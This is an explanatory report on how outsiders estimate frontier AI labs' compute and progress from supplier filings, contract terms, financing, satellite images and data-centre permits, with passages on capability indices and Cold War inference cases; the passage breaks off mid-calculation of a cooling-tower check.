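# What outsiders can infer about frontier AI labs from compute deals, energy contracts, hiring and revenue

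## What commercial traces are and what they can show

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general AI models. The US labs with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Each chooses what to publish about its models and when, but none can build a model alone. Chip makers report their sales to shareholders, cloud companies disclose their contracts, local governments post building permits, and the labs themselves advertise for staff. Records like these are commercial traces, which are evidence of a lab's buying, building, hiring or selling that outsiders can see even if the lab chooses not to report its research progress.

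People who follow the industry read these traces largely to judge whether a lab is further ahead than it says. A lab may finish a model months before releasing it, or never release it at all, so its public models show only the minimum it can do. The traces could in principle reveal more, but whether they do depends on where each one sits between the money that goes into a lab and the model that comes out.

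### From money to model

A lab uses money from investors and customers to sign contracts, mostly with cloud companies that own data centres and rent out the machines in them. The contracts bring chips and electric power to a site. Once the chips are running, the lab has working compute, meaning the AI chip capacity it can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. It divides that compute between research (experiments and training) and serving (answering customers). Research produces a model, which earns revenue that helps pay for the next contracts.

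The early links leave records on both sides of a deal. A purchase commitment is money the buyer has contracted to spend, usually over many years and sometimes with a right to cancel. The supplier reports the same deal as contract backlog, which is signed business it has not yet delivered.

The time between signing a contract and getting compute varies widely. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry through such records, describes a fast case in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 was already running, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A lab that needs a new site waits much longer, though the largest projects now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

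The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a working data centre. Chip makers book revenue when they deliver hardware, and the first recipient may be a firm that assembles servers, so a sold chip can spend weeks or months in transit or installation, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter, but says detailed evidence is scarce. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, disclosed an installation time of about three months and later cut it to weeks. But in early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's new GB200 chips for months.

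| Trace | Link in the chain | Timing against a capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds, purchase commitments, contract backlog | Money and contracts | Before, by a few months (running site) to several years (new site) |
| Permits, grid requests, land clearing | Power and buildings | Before, by up to about two years of construction plus training time |
| Chip sales | Chips | Before, by about one quarter plus training time |
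| Completed, powered buildings | Working compute | Before, by the months that experiments and training take |
| Job postings | Research, serving or sales, depending on the post | Before, by the months it takes to hire someone and for the work to pay off |
| Run-rate revenue | Sales of a finished model | After release, by weeks to months |

The allowances for training, hiring and sales are rules of thumb, and a lab can beat or miss any of them.

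A deeper problem with "before" and "after" is that the chain is a loop. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on public AI indicators, puts the sequence the other way round from the table: capability improves first, then firms invest, then productivity rises. Both orders are right, because a successful model brings in customers and investors, and their money pays for the compute behind its successor. So an outsider cannot tell from an enormous contract alone whether the lab signed it because it already had a result or because it hoped for one.

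### The units

Labs use many kinds of chip, and analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that most frontier training probably uses. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion such operations a second, so

H100e = (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

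Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. This is a theoretical maximum that doesn't account for idle time or for memory, which Soto and colleagues describe as a tightening constraint on large models.

Data-centre builders measure capacity in gigawatts (billions of watts) instead. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the power needed for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Capacity can refer to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or to facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies'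 sites and by 1.4 for most others. A "one-gigawatt" site may therefore hold a full gigawatt of computing equipment or only about 0.7, depending on whether its owner means IT power or facility power. Actual consumption is lower than capacity, averaging 60–80% of it by Epoch AI's estimate.

Compute grows faster than power capacity because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year.

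The company that owns compute is also often not the lab that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Google owns a vast fleet, but Google DeepMind gets only part of it, since Google rents out much of the rest and runs its own products on some. Many of the best records of a lab's compute are therefore in another company's name.

The split between research compute and serving compute matters most for judging hidden progress, and it is the hardest thing to see. Satellite photographs and building permits don't reveal it, because the same chips can be used to train a model one week and serve customers' requests the next. Epoch AI relies on reported figures to put OpenAI's 2025 split at about even, with a higher share for research in 2024.

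Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is well above its revenue over the past year. If a lab takes in $100 million in January and grows by 10% a month, it takes in about $285 million in December. That is a run-rate of $3.4 billion, but the lab's revenue for the year is only $2.1 billion. Analysts annualise costs in the same way. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Multiplied by four, that is a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion.

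### Inputs and results: two older cases

Outsiders were drawing this kind of inference long before AI. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the CIA estimated the electricity supply of Soviet atomic plants from a photograph in the magazine *Ogonëk*. Charles Reeves, a power engineer working for the agency, showed Lowenhaupt the photograph in August 1958. It was of the control room that directed electricity across the Urals, and censors had taped over the names and meters on the wall board. Reeves had run a similar room in Boston, and he recognised one hydroelectric station from the way its transmission lines joined up. He worked outwards from there for months, checking the board against about a hundred Soviet press references, reports from returned prisoners of war and some local photographs. In April 1959 he estimated the supply to the uranium enrichment plant at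 Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the estimate was about 10% too high.

The CIA wanted this number because such a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes and could be calculated from it. Without such a rule, Reeves could conclude far less. He found that another complex, near Nizhnyaya Tura, drew up to 100 megawatts, but he did not know what the power was for. Only the U-2's photographs showed that it was a site for making and storing nuclear weapons.

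In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to infer which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, but his colleagues would not tell him the answer. He looked up which companies produced the candidate metals, compared their share prices, and picked lithium because shares in Lithium Corporation of America had soared. RAND made him withdraw his paper, which is now lost.

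Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the study from newspaper archives. Between the end of 1953 and the last trading day before the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954, Lithium Corporation rose from $5.125 to $8.875, or 73%. Over the same two months a beryllium producer gained 10% and a thallium producer 2%, while a thorium producer lost 12%. Lithium did stand out, though less than Alchian remembered. He recalled a price of about $13 by the December before the test, but Newhard's archive prices reach that level only on March 23, three weeks after the explosion. The idea was also not wholly secret, since *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in 1952. A stricter re-test by Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, upheld the inference but found it somewhat sensitive to the period chosen as normal. People retell this story because Alchian was right, and similar guesses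 that failed would have been forgotten.

At best, outsiders could use the share price to identify an ingredient, but not to predict how powerful the bomb would be. Even the bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had missed a reaction in one form of lithium.

Outsiders can use contracts, permits and chip sales to establish what resources an AI lab has, sometimes quite precisely. But no fixed rule converts research compute into capability, so they need separate measurements of the models to test how closely the two move together.

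### Two yardsticks of capability

Most tests of AI models wear out. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers score their models, saturate within one to three years, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and after that every good model scores near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by stitching together 41 benchmarks, old and new, through the models that have taken more than one of them. The method comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI fits all of these together from the formula

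expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should climb from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

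Benchmarks tend to rank models alike, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data, which gives some support for summarising them in a single index. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. The index is much less decisive between close rivals. In Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with overlapping 90% intervals of 151.5–158.4 and 149.0–157.0. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can also underrate a specialised model and overrate one whose developer has tuned it to the benchmarks.

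The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the spacing of the points comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. This weakens any claim that progress has, say, doubled in speed, but has little effect on claims about which of two models is better.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is based on how long skilled people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they work as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve of success against length, and finds the length at which the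 curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points on the index corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

Time horizons given in hours are easy to misread. METR (2026) warned in January that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace, and that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March METR (2026) traced much of this uncertainty to the task set, which then had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. The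 tasks are mostly software work, and the people METR times know less about each task than professionals doing the same work in their own jobs, which probably makes the human times too long. Soto and colleagues point out that a long horizon shows only that a model can do the work, not whether using it would be worth the cost.

Both measures require someone to run the model. Outsiders have no score for an unreleased model unless the lab publishes results or gives a tester access, so someone who infers from the traces that such a model exists may have to wait for its release to find out how good it is.

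## Reading chip and cloud contracts through suppliers' filings

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so outsiders trying to learn about it can start with the companies that supply it. Many of these suppliers are listed on US stock exchanges and must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their quarterly and annual reports (forms 10-Q and 10-K) give the size of the contract backlog and often the share of revenue from the biggest customers. A company going public also files a prospectus (form S-1), which usually has more detail on individual contracts.

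An outsider can turn these filings into a picture of a lab's plans in four steps:

1. Find the deal in a supplier's accounts, either as a jump in backlog or as a newly disclosed contract.
2. Work out who the customer is, if the supplier does not name it.
3. Split the headline figure into the most the lab may buy, the amount it has committed to buy, the part it cannot cancel, and the part the supplier has already delivered.
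4. Spread the sum over the years of the contract.

Only then is it worth converting the dollars into chips.

### Finding the deal

US accounts list backlog as "remaining performance obligations". It behaves like a bank balance:

closing backlog = opening backlog + new contracts − work delivered − cancellations

A rise in backlog therefore tends to understate new business. Oracle, a software company that now also builds AI data centres on a huge scale, reported in June that its backlog was $638 billion at the end of May 2026 (Oracle, 2026). Three months later the backlog had risen by $26 billion to $664 billion, although Oracle had booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in that time (Oracle, 2026).

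Some deals never appear in a supplier's filings, so an outsider who finds nothing there can't conclude that there is no deal. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, searched suppliers' documents for Anthropic's contracts and found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a July filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre developer. But Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, was in a CoreWeave press release and in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

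### Naming the customer

Suppliers sometimes name the customer and disclose contract terms in their filings. In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX named Anthropic as the customer for Colossus and gave the price, end date and notice period. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the passage on his blog.

Oracle was less open. On June 30, 2025, it disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 fiscal year, without naming the buyer. The trade news site SiliconANGLE (2025) thought OpenAI was the most likely buyer because the two companies were already partners. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. In September Oracle (2025) announced a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% in a year, and attributed the increase to four contracts with three unnamed customers.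 On Oracle's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, chief executive Safra Catz said the backlog had grown by $317 billion in one quarter and listed OpenAI among several AI customers.

Within days, *Oracle, OpenAI Sign Massive $300 Billion Cloud Computing Deal* (Jin, 2025) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. *OpenAI and Oracle's $300B Stargate Deal*, in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, cautioned that nobody had yet published a binding disclosure. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank (2025) confirmed the deal on September 23, announcing that a July agreement for up to 4.5 gigawatts was worth more than $300 billion.

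The identification is well supported, because $300 billion is about 95% of the quarter's rise in backlog. But the annual rates don't match, since $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, twice the rate in the June disclosure. The payments may rise over time, or the June contract may have been only part of the deal.

Nvidia sells mostly to cloud companies and server makers, so labs usually get its chips through those customers. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI considers it almost certainly the developer that uses the most Nvidia compute through cloud services. The amount of revenue is much less clear. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for disclosing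 a big customer, but Epoch AI could not tell from Nvidia's wording whether OpenAI had passed it.

The customer named in a supplier's filing is not necessarily the one using the capacity. CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus attributed 62% of the company's 2024 revenue to Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's main cloud supplier and reportedly rented much of the capacity on OpenAI's behalf. By 2026 CoreWeave was also one of OpenAI's main direct suppliers. An analyst who credited the early capacity to Microsoft's own products would have missed some of OpenAI's compute, while adding CoreWeave's capacity to everything OpenAI got through Microsoft would have counted some of it twice.

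### The Broadcom order

The best-known wrong guess concerns Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other companies. In September 2025, Broadcom told investors that an unnamed customer had placed a $10 billion order. According to the research firm TrendForce, many people assumed the buyer was OpenAI. The guess was reasonable because press reports had said OpenAI was developing its own chip with Broadcom. Later that month, Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* still described OpenAI as an apparent big future buyer of Broadcom's custom chips.

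In October a Broadcom executive said on CNBC that OpenAI was not the customer. On December 11 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer. SiliconANGLE (2025) described Anthropic as one of the first companies to use Google's newest chip.

Anthropic had ordered complete racks of Ironwood, a version of the TPU, which Broadcom develops with Google. People had misunderstood the product because "custom chip" suggested a processor that the buyer had designed for its own use. Tan explained on the December call, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*, that other AI companies had begun using Google's chips. Anthropic was already renting TPUs from Google, so anyone who considered that Broadcom might sell a Google chip to a third company had a clue pointing to Anthropic.

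A mistake like this throws off a comparison between the two labs by $20 billion, because it adds $10 billion of chips to OpenAI's total and takes $10 billion from Anthropic's. By the time Tan named Anthropic, it had placed another order for $11 billion.

At first, the Oracle guess and the Broadcom guess looked about equally good, since each relied on a known partnership and a plausible size. A second source later matched the Oracle contract in size, but no comparable evidence linked OpenAI to the Broadcom order. Until a second source provides such a match for an unnamed order, it is safer to divide the order among the possible customers by probability than to assign it all to the most likely one.

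### How much of the headline is firm

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows that a deal's headline value can be much larger than the amount the buyer is obliged to pay. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totals at nearly $45 billion. But either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice, and three months at the full price is $3.75 billion, about a twelfth of that total.

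Outsiders could sort most of a lab's contracts this way once Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), except the Google minimum, which Anthropic raised from $114.5 billion a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

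| Supplier | Amount | Type of figure | Ends | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum | May 2033 | A serious, unfixed breach, or non-delivery of part of the capacity |
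| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Ceiling | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others (TPU capacity) | $125–150 billion | Estimate | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |

The three minimums total $276.2 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays even this money only as the suppliers deliver capacity. Zinner cautions that a supplier's right to payment doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the cash.

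The SpaceXAI figure had nearly tripled since May, but most of it was still optional. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December. If it gave notice as soon as the fixed periods ended, its commitment would end by about the end of June 2027. From December through June it would owe roughly $22 billion, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

OpenAI has published no such document. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, but for $688 billion of them neither the suppliers' filings nor the companies' announcements give cancellation terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these sources whether OpenAI is as tightly bound as Anthropic or much less so.

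Deals announced in gigawatts often state only a maximum, too. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips, with installation due to start in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). "Up to" sets no minimum, so an outsider's estimate shouldn't count the full 2 gigawatts for 2027, and it should count none of the deal for 2026, before installation starts.

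### Spreading the money over time

Dividing a contract's value evenly over its length can overstate the first year's revenue. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* quotes Oracle's timetable for its September 2025 backlog of $455 billion. Oracle expected to turn 10% into revenue within a year (about $46 billion), 25% over the following two years (about $57 billion a year), 34% over the two after that (about $77 billion a year), and the rest later. An even split over five years would give $91 billion a year, double Oracle's own figure for the first year.

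Some evidence suggests that backlog of this kind turns into working data centres. Alongside the 2025 figures, Catz forecast cloud infrastructure revenue of $18 billion for the fiscal year to May 2026, and said that most of her five-year forecast was already in the backlog. Actual revenue for that year was $18.1 billion. She forecast $32 billion for the next year, and revenue in its first quarter was $7.4 billion, an annual rate of nearly $30 billion. Oracle also delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 AI chips in that quarter.

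That covers only a little over one year of a five-year plan, though, and the forecast rises to $144 billion in the final year. At the current pace of infrastructure revenue, Oracle would need more than twenty years to work through its $664 billion backlog.

For Anthropic, an even split errs in the opposite direction. The second amendment to its prospectus, on November 10, put its total purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the timetable:

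| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Splitting the total evenly would give about $47 billion a year, well under half the planned rate for the years just before 2031, because long leases lower the average.

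A timetable of long contracts also omits the compute a lab rents at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute bill for the quarter. Even an outsider who knew every multi-year contract would have badly underestimated how much compute Anthropic was using at the time.

### Checking a press tally against the filings

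Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the most ambitious outside count of its contracts was The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (September 2026), which put the capacity at 14.8 gigawatts. Readers of the prospectus could not agree on a total, though it seemed to offer a direct check. Within a day, *Fortune* alone published three versions: Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*; Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*; and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

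| Count | Date (2026) | Total | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | September | $517 billion | Compute deals over 11 months |
| Forlini | October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals, plus TPU capacity from 2028 |
| Kahn | October 26 | $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases alone, or with chip leases |
| Tully | October 27 | $630 billion | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
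| First amendment | November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |
| AIStockWire | November 14 | $671.5 billion | Signed compute contracts at face value, without data-centre leases |

Most of the disagreement is about scope. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which Anthropic leases computing equipment in data centres that partners run for it. That rent, the top of the $125–150 billion TPU range and Kahn's $475 billion add up to almost exactly the $750 billion in his article, so he probably reached it that way.

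The November totals are larger mainly because they include leases of every kind. Of the $900.9 billion, $451.2 billion is rent on leases that had not started by the end of September. Some of these leases depend on the landlord getting permits or finance, and Anthropic can terminate others. AIStockWire excludes data-centre leases from its main count because a tenant often resells the space as cloud computing, so adding leases to cloud contracts could count the same money twice.

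The fairest comparison for the September tally is therefore Tully's $630 billion. The tally is $113 billion, or 18%, lower. Timing could explain the whole difference, because Anthropic only began signing its Direct agreements, which total $125.2 billion in rent, around September 30. It was also still signing SpaceX deals in October.

But a total can be about right even if its parts are wrong. Press reports had put Anthropic's Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years, while the October filing gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over about seven. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements. If they do, any tally that used the $200 billion figure overstated that contract by more than $85 billion, and came close to the right total only by missing a similar amount elsewhere.

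The $517 billion figure was therefore a good estimate of what Anthropic had signed, but too high for what it must pay, since only about 70% of Tully's total, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable.

The 14.8 gigawatts figure is harder to check and probably less firm. In May Anthropic (2026) announced 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom and up to 5 from Amazon. Adding up to 2 gigawatts from AMD and up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia chips under an earlier deal brings the total to 13 gigawatts, but 8 of those are upper limits.

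### Signals that mislead

The weakest kind of announcement is a letter of intent, in which two companies describe a deal they have not yet agreed to. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced one for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the data centres opened. Two months later Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that there was no assurance of a final agreement. In February 2026 it announced an investment of $30 billion. When adding up a lab's compute deals, it is sensible to count a letter of intent as zero until a supplier reports a contract.

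Suppliers also fund some of labs' orders through loans and investments. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of its chip deal. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in spring 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9% interest, which accumulates instead of falling due in cash.

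Supplier financing doesn't affect how much computing the chips can do, but it makes a big order weaker evidence that a lab is rich or confident. For Anthropic the effect is limited, because the further financing on offer from Broadcom, Google and Amazon comes to $77 billion, about a sixth of its non-cancellable commitments. Of this, Amazon releases up to $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, so if Anthropic draws on that money, some of the capacity has probably arrived.

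Financing also creates more records of the same chips. In June 2026 Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan for a separate company to borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom partly protecting the lenders. capefearadvisors later found parts of that arrangement in four other companies' filings. The same hardware can appear as a chip sale, a debt, a guarantee and a lease, so an analyst who adds these up will count it several times.

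Cancellations can mislead as much as orders. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data-centre operators. They suggested that Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed, and many investors took the report as a sign that demand for AI was weakening. Microsoft answered that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year to June. It spent about $88 billion, up from $56 billion the year before, and opened more than 2 gigawatts of new capacity, perhaps ten times as much as the cancelled leases.

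## Measuring data centres from satellite images and permits

A contract shows how much computing a lab has arranged to buy, but the lab can't train anything on it until someone has built the data centre, connected the power and installed the chips. Much of that work happens outdoors or requires a local government permit, so outsiders can check whether the contracted capacity is being built.

Epoch AI keeps a public database of these sites. It covered 13 large US data centres at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites around the world with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers go about it, which comes down to six steps:

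1. Learn that a site exists, usually from news or a company announcement.
2. Find it on satellite images and recognise it by its cooling units, backup generators and substation.
3. Date the construction from repeated images.
4. Read the air-quality permit and other local filings.
5. Estimate the power capacity, often by counting the cooling units.
6. Infer which chips are inside, and how many.

### Finding a site

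The researchers usually have a lead before they turn to satellite images. The *New York Times* first alerted them to Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They knew little more than the county, so they searched images of it for a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Searching for one site sometimes leads them to others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

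Developers can delay discovery by buying land through a shell company whose name nobody connects with them, and by asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. A search of the permit records for "Amazon" or "Meta" then finds nothing, even if the permit is public. Satellites still photograph the construction, but somebody has to know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that such imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

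Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and sit on the roof or around the building. The backup generators, usually diesel, are rows of plain boxes without fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is normally a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, although in China and some hot countries it may be indoors. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

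The cooling equipment is the hardest of these to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry that much heat away efficiently, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips to absorb it. The liquid then passes the heat to water, which carries it to large machines outside.

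*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz also argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from images. Satellites can't see the chips, so Epoch AI's method also depends on evidence about who owns the building and what that company has been buying. It works best at the largest sites, which attract the most reporting.

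### Dating the construction

A data centre opens in stages over months or years, so one image is of limited use. Sentinel-2, a European satellite, provides free and frequent images in which each pixel covers about ten metres. They are good enough to show when builders clear the land and when roofs go on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and recent ones can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight visible stages:

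site clearing → planning of the data halls → foundations → steel frame → roof → cladding → cooling and substations → commissioning

Its study of a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows why a company's own timetable needs checking. An image from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In October Khazna said it had broken ground, which was consistent with an image from the day before the announcement. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. But in an image from April 3, the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then said in its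 April update that it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

Dates estimated from images also have errors. New images and filings come in at irregular intervals, so Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it. If two images are far apart in time, that date could be weeks or months too early.

A data centre's exterior hardly changes once the building is finished, so analysts need other evidence that the chips are running. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones. Pollution is another sign. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to detect rising emissions from the gas plant that powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

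### Reading the permit

Local governments in the United States often publish permits online. The most useful is usually the air-quality permit, which a data centre needs because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. At a minimum, it lists the number of generators and each one's capacity. For instance, the plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings.

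Multiplying the number of backup generators by their capacity gives a site's total backup power. This can serve as an estimate of facility power when the developer has installed enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, as many do. But some sites have far less, and this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres, so estimates based on permits can seriously understate their power.

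Permits are the best guide to what a developer intends, because they cover buildings that don't exist yet, but plans can change. The developer Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Where a permit and a recent image differ on how much equipment is in place, the image is better evidence of current capacity, though estimates from it are less exact.

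### From cooling units to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from features that are visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It derived the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then turn heat into electrical power:

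IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × overhead factor

Cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers, so a site's cooling capacity is somewhat larger than its IT power but smaller than its facility power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first part of this calculation. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those dimensions the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the building gives the towers' capacity in a different form, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

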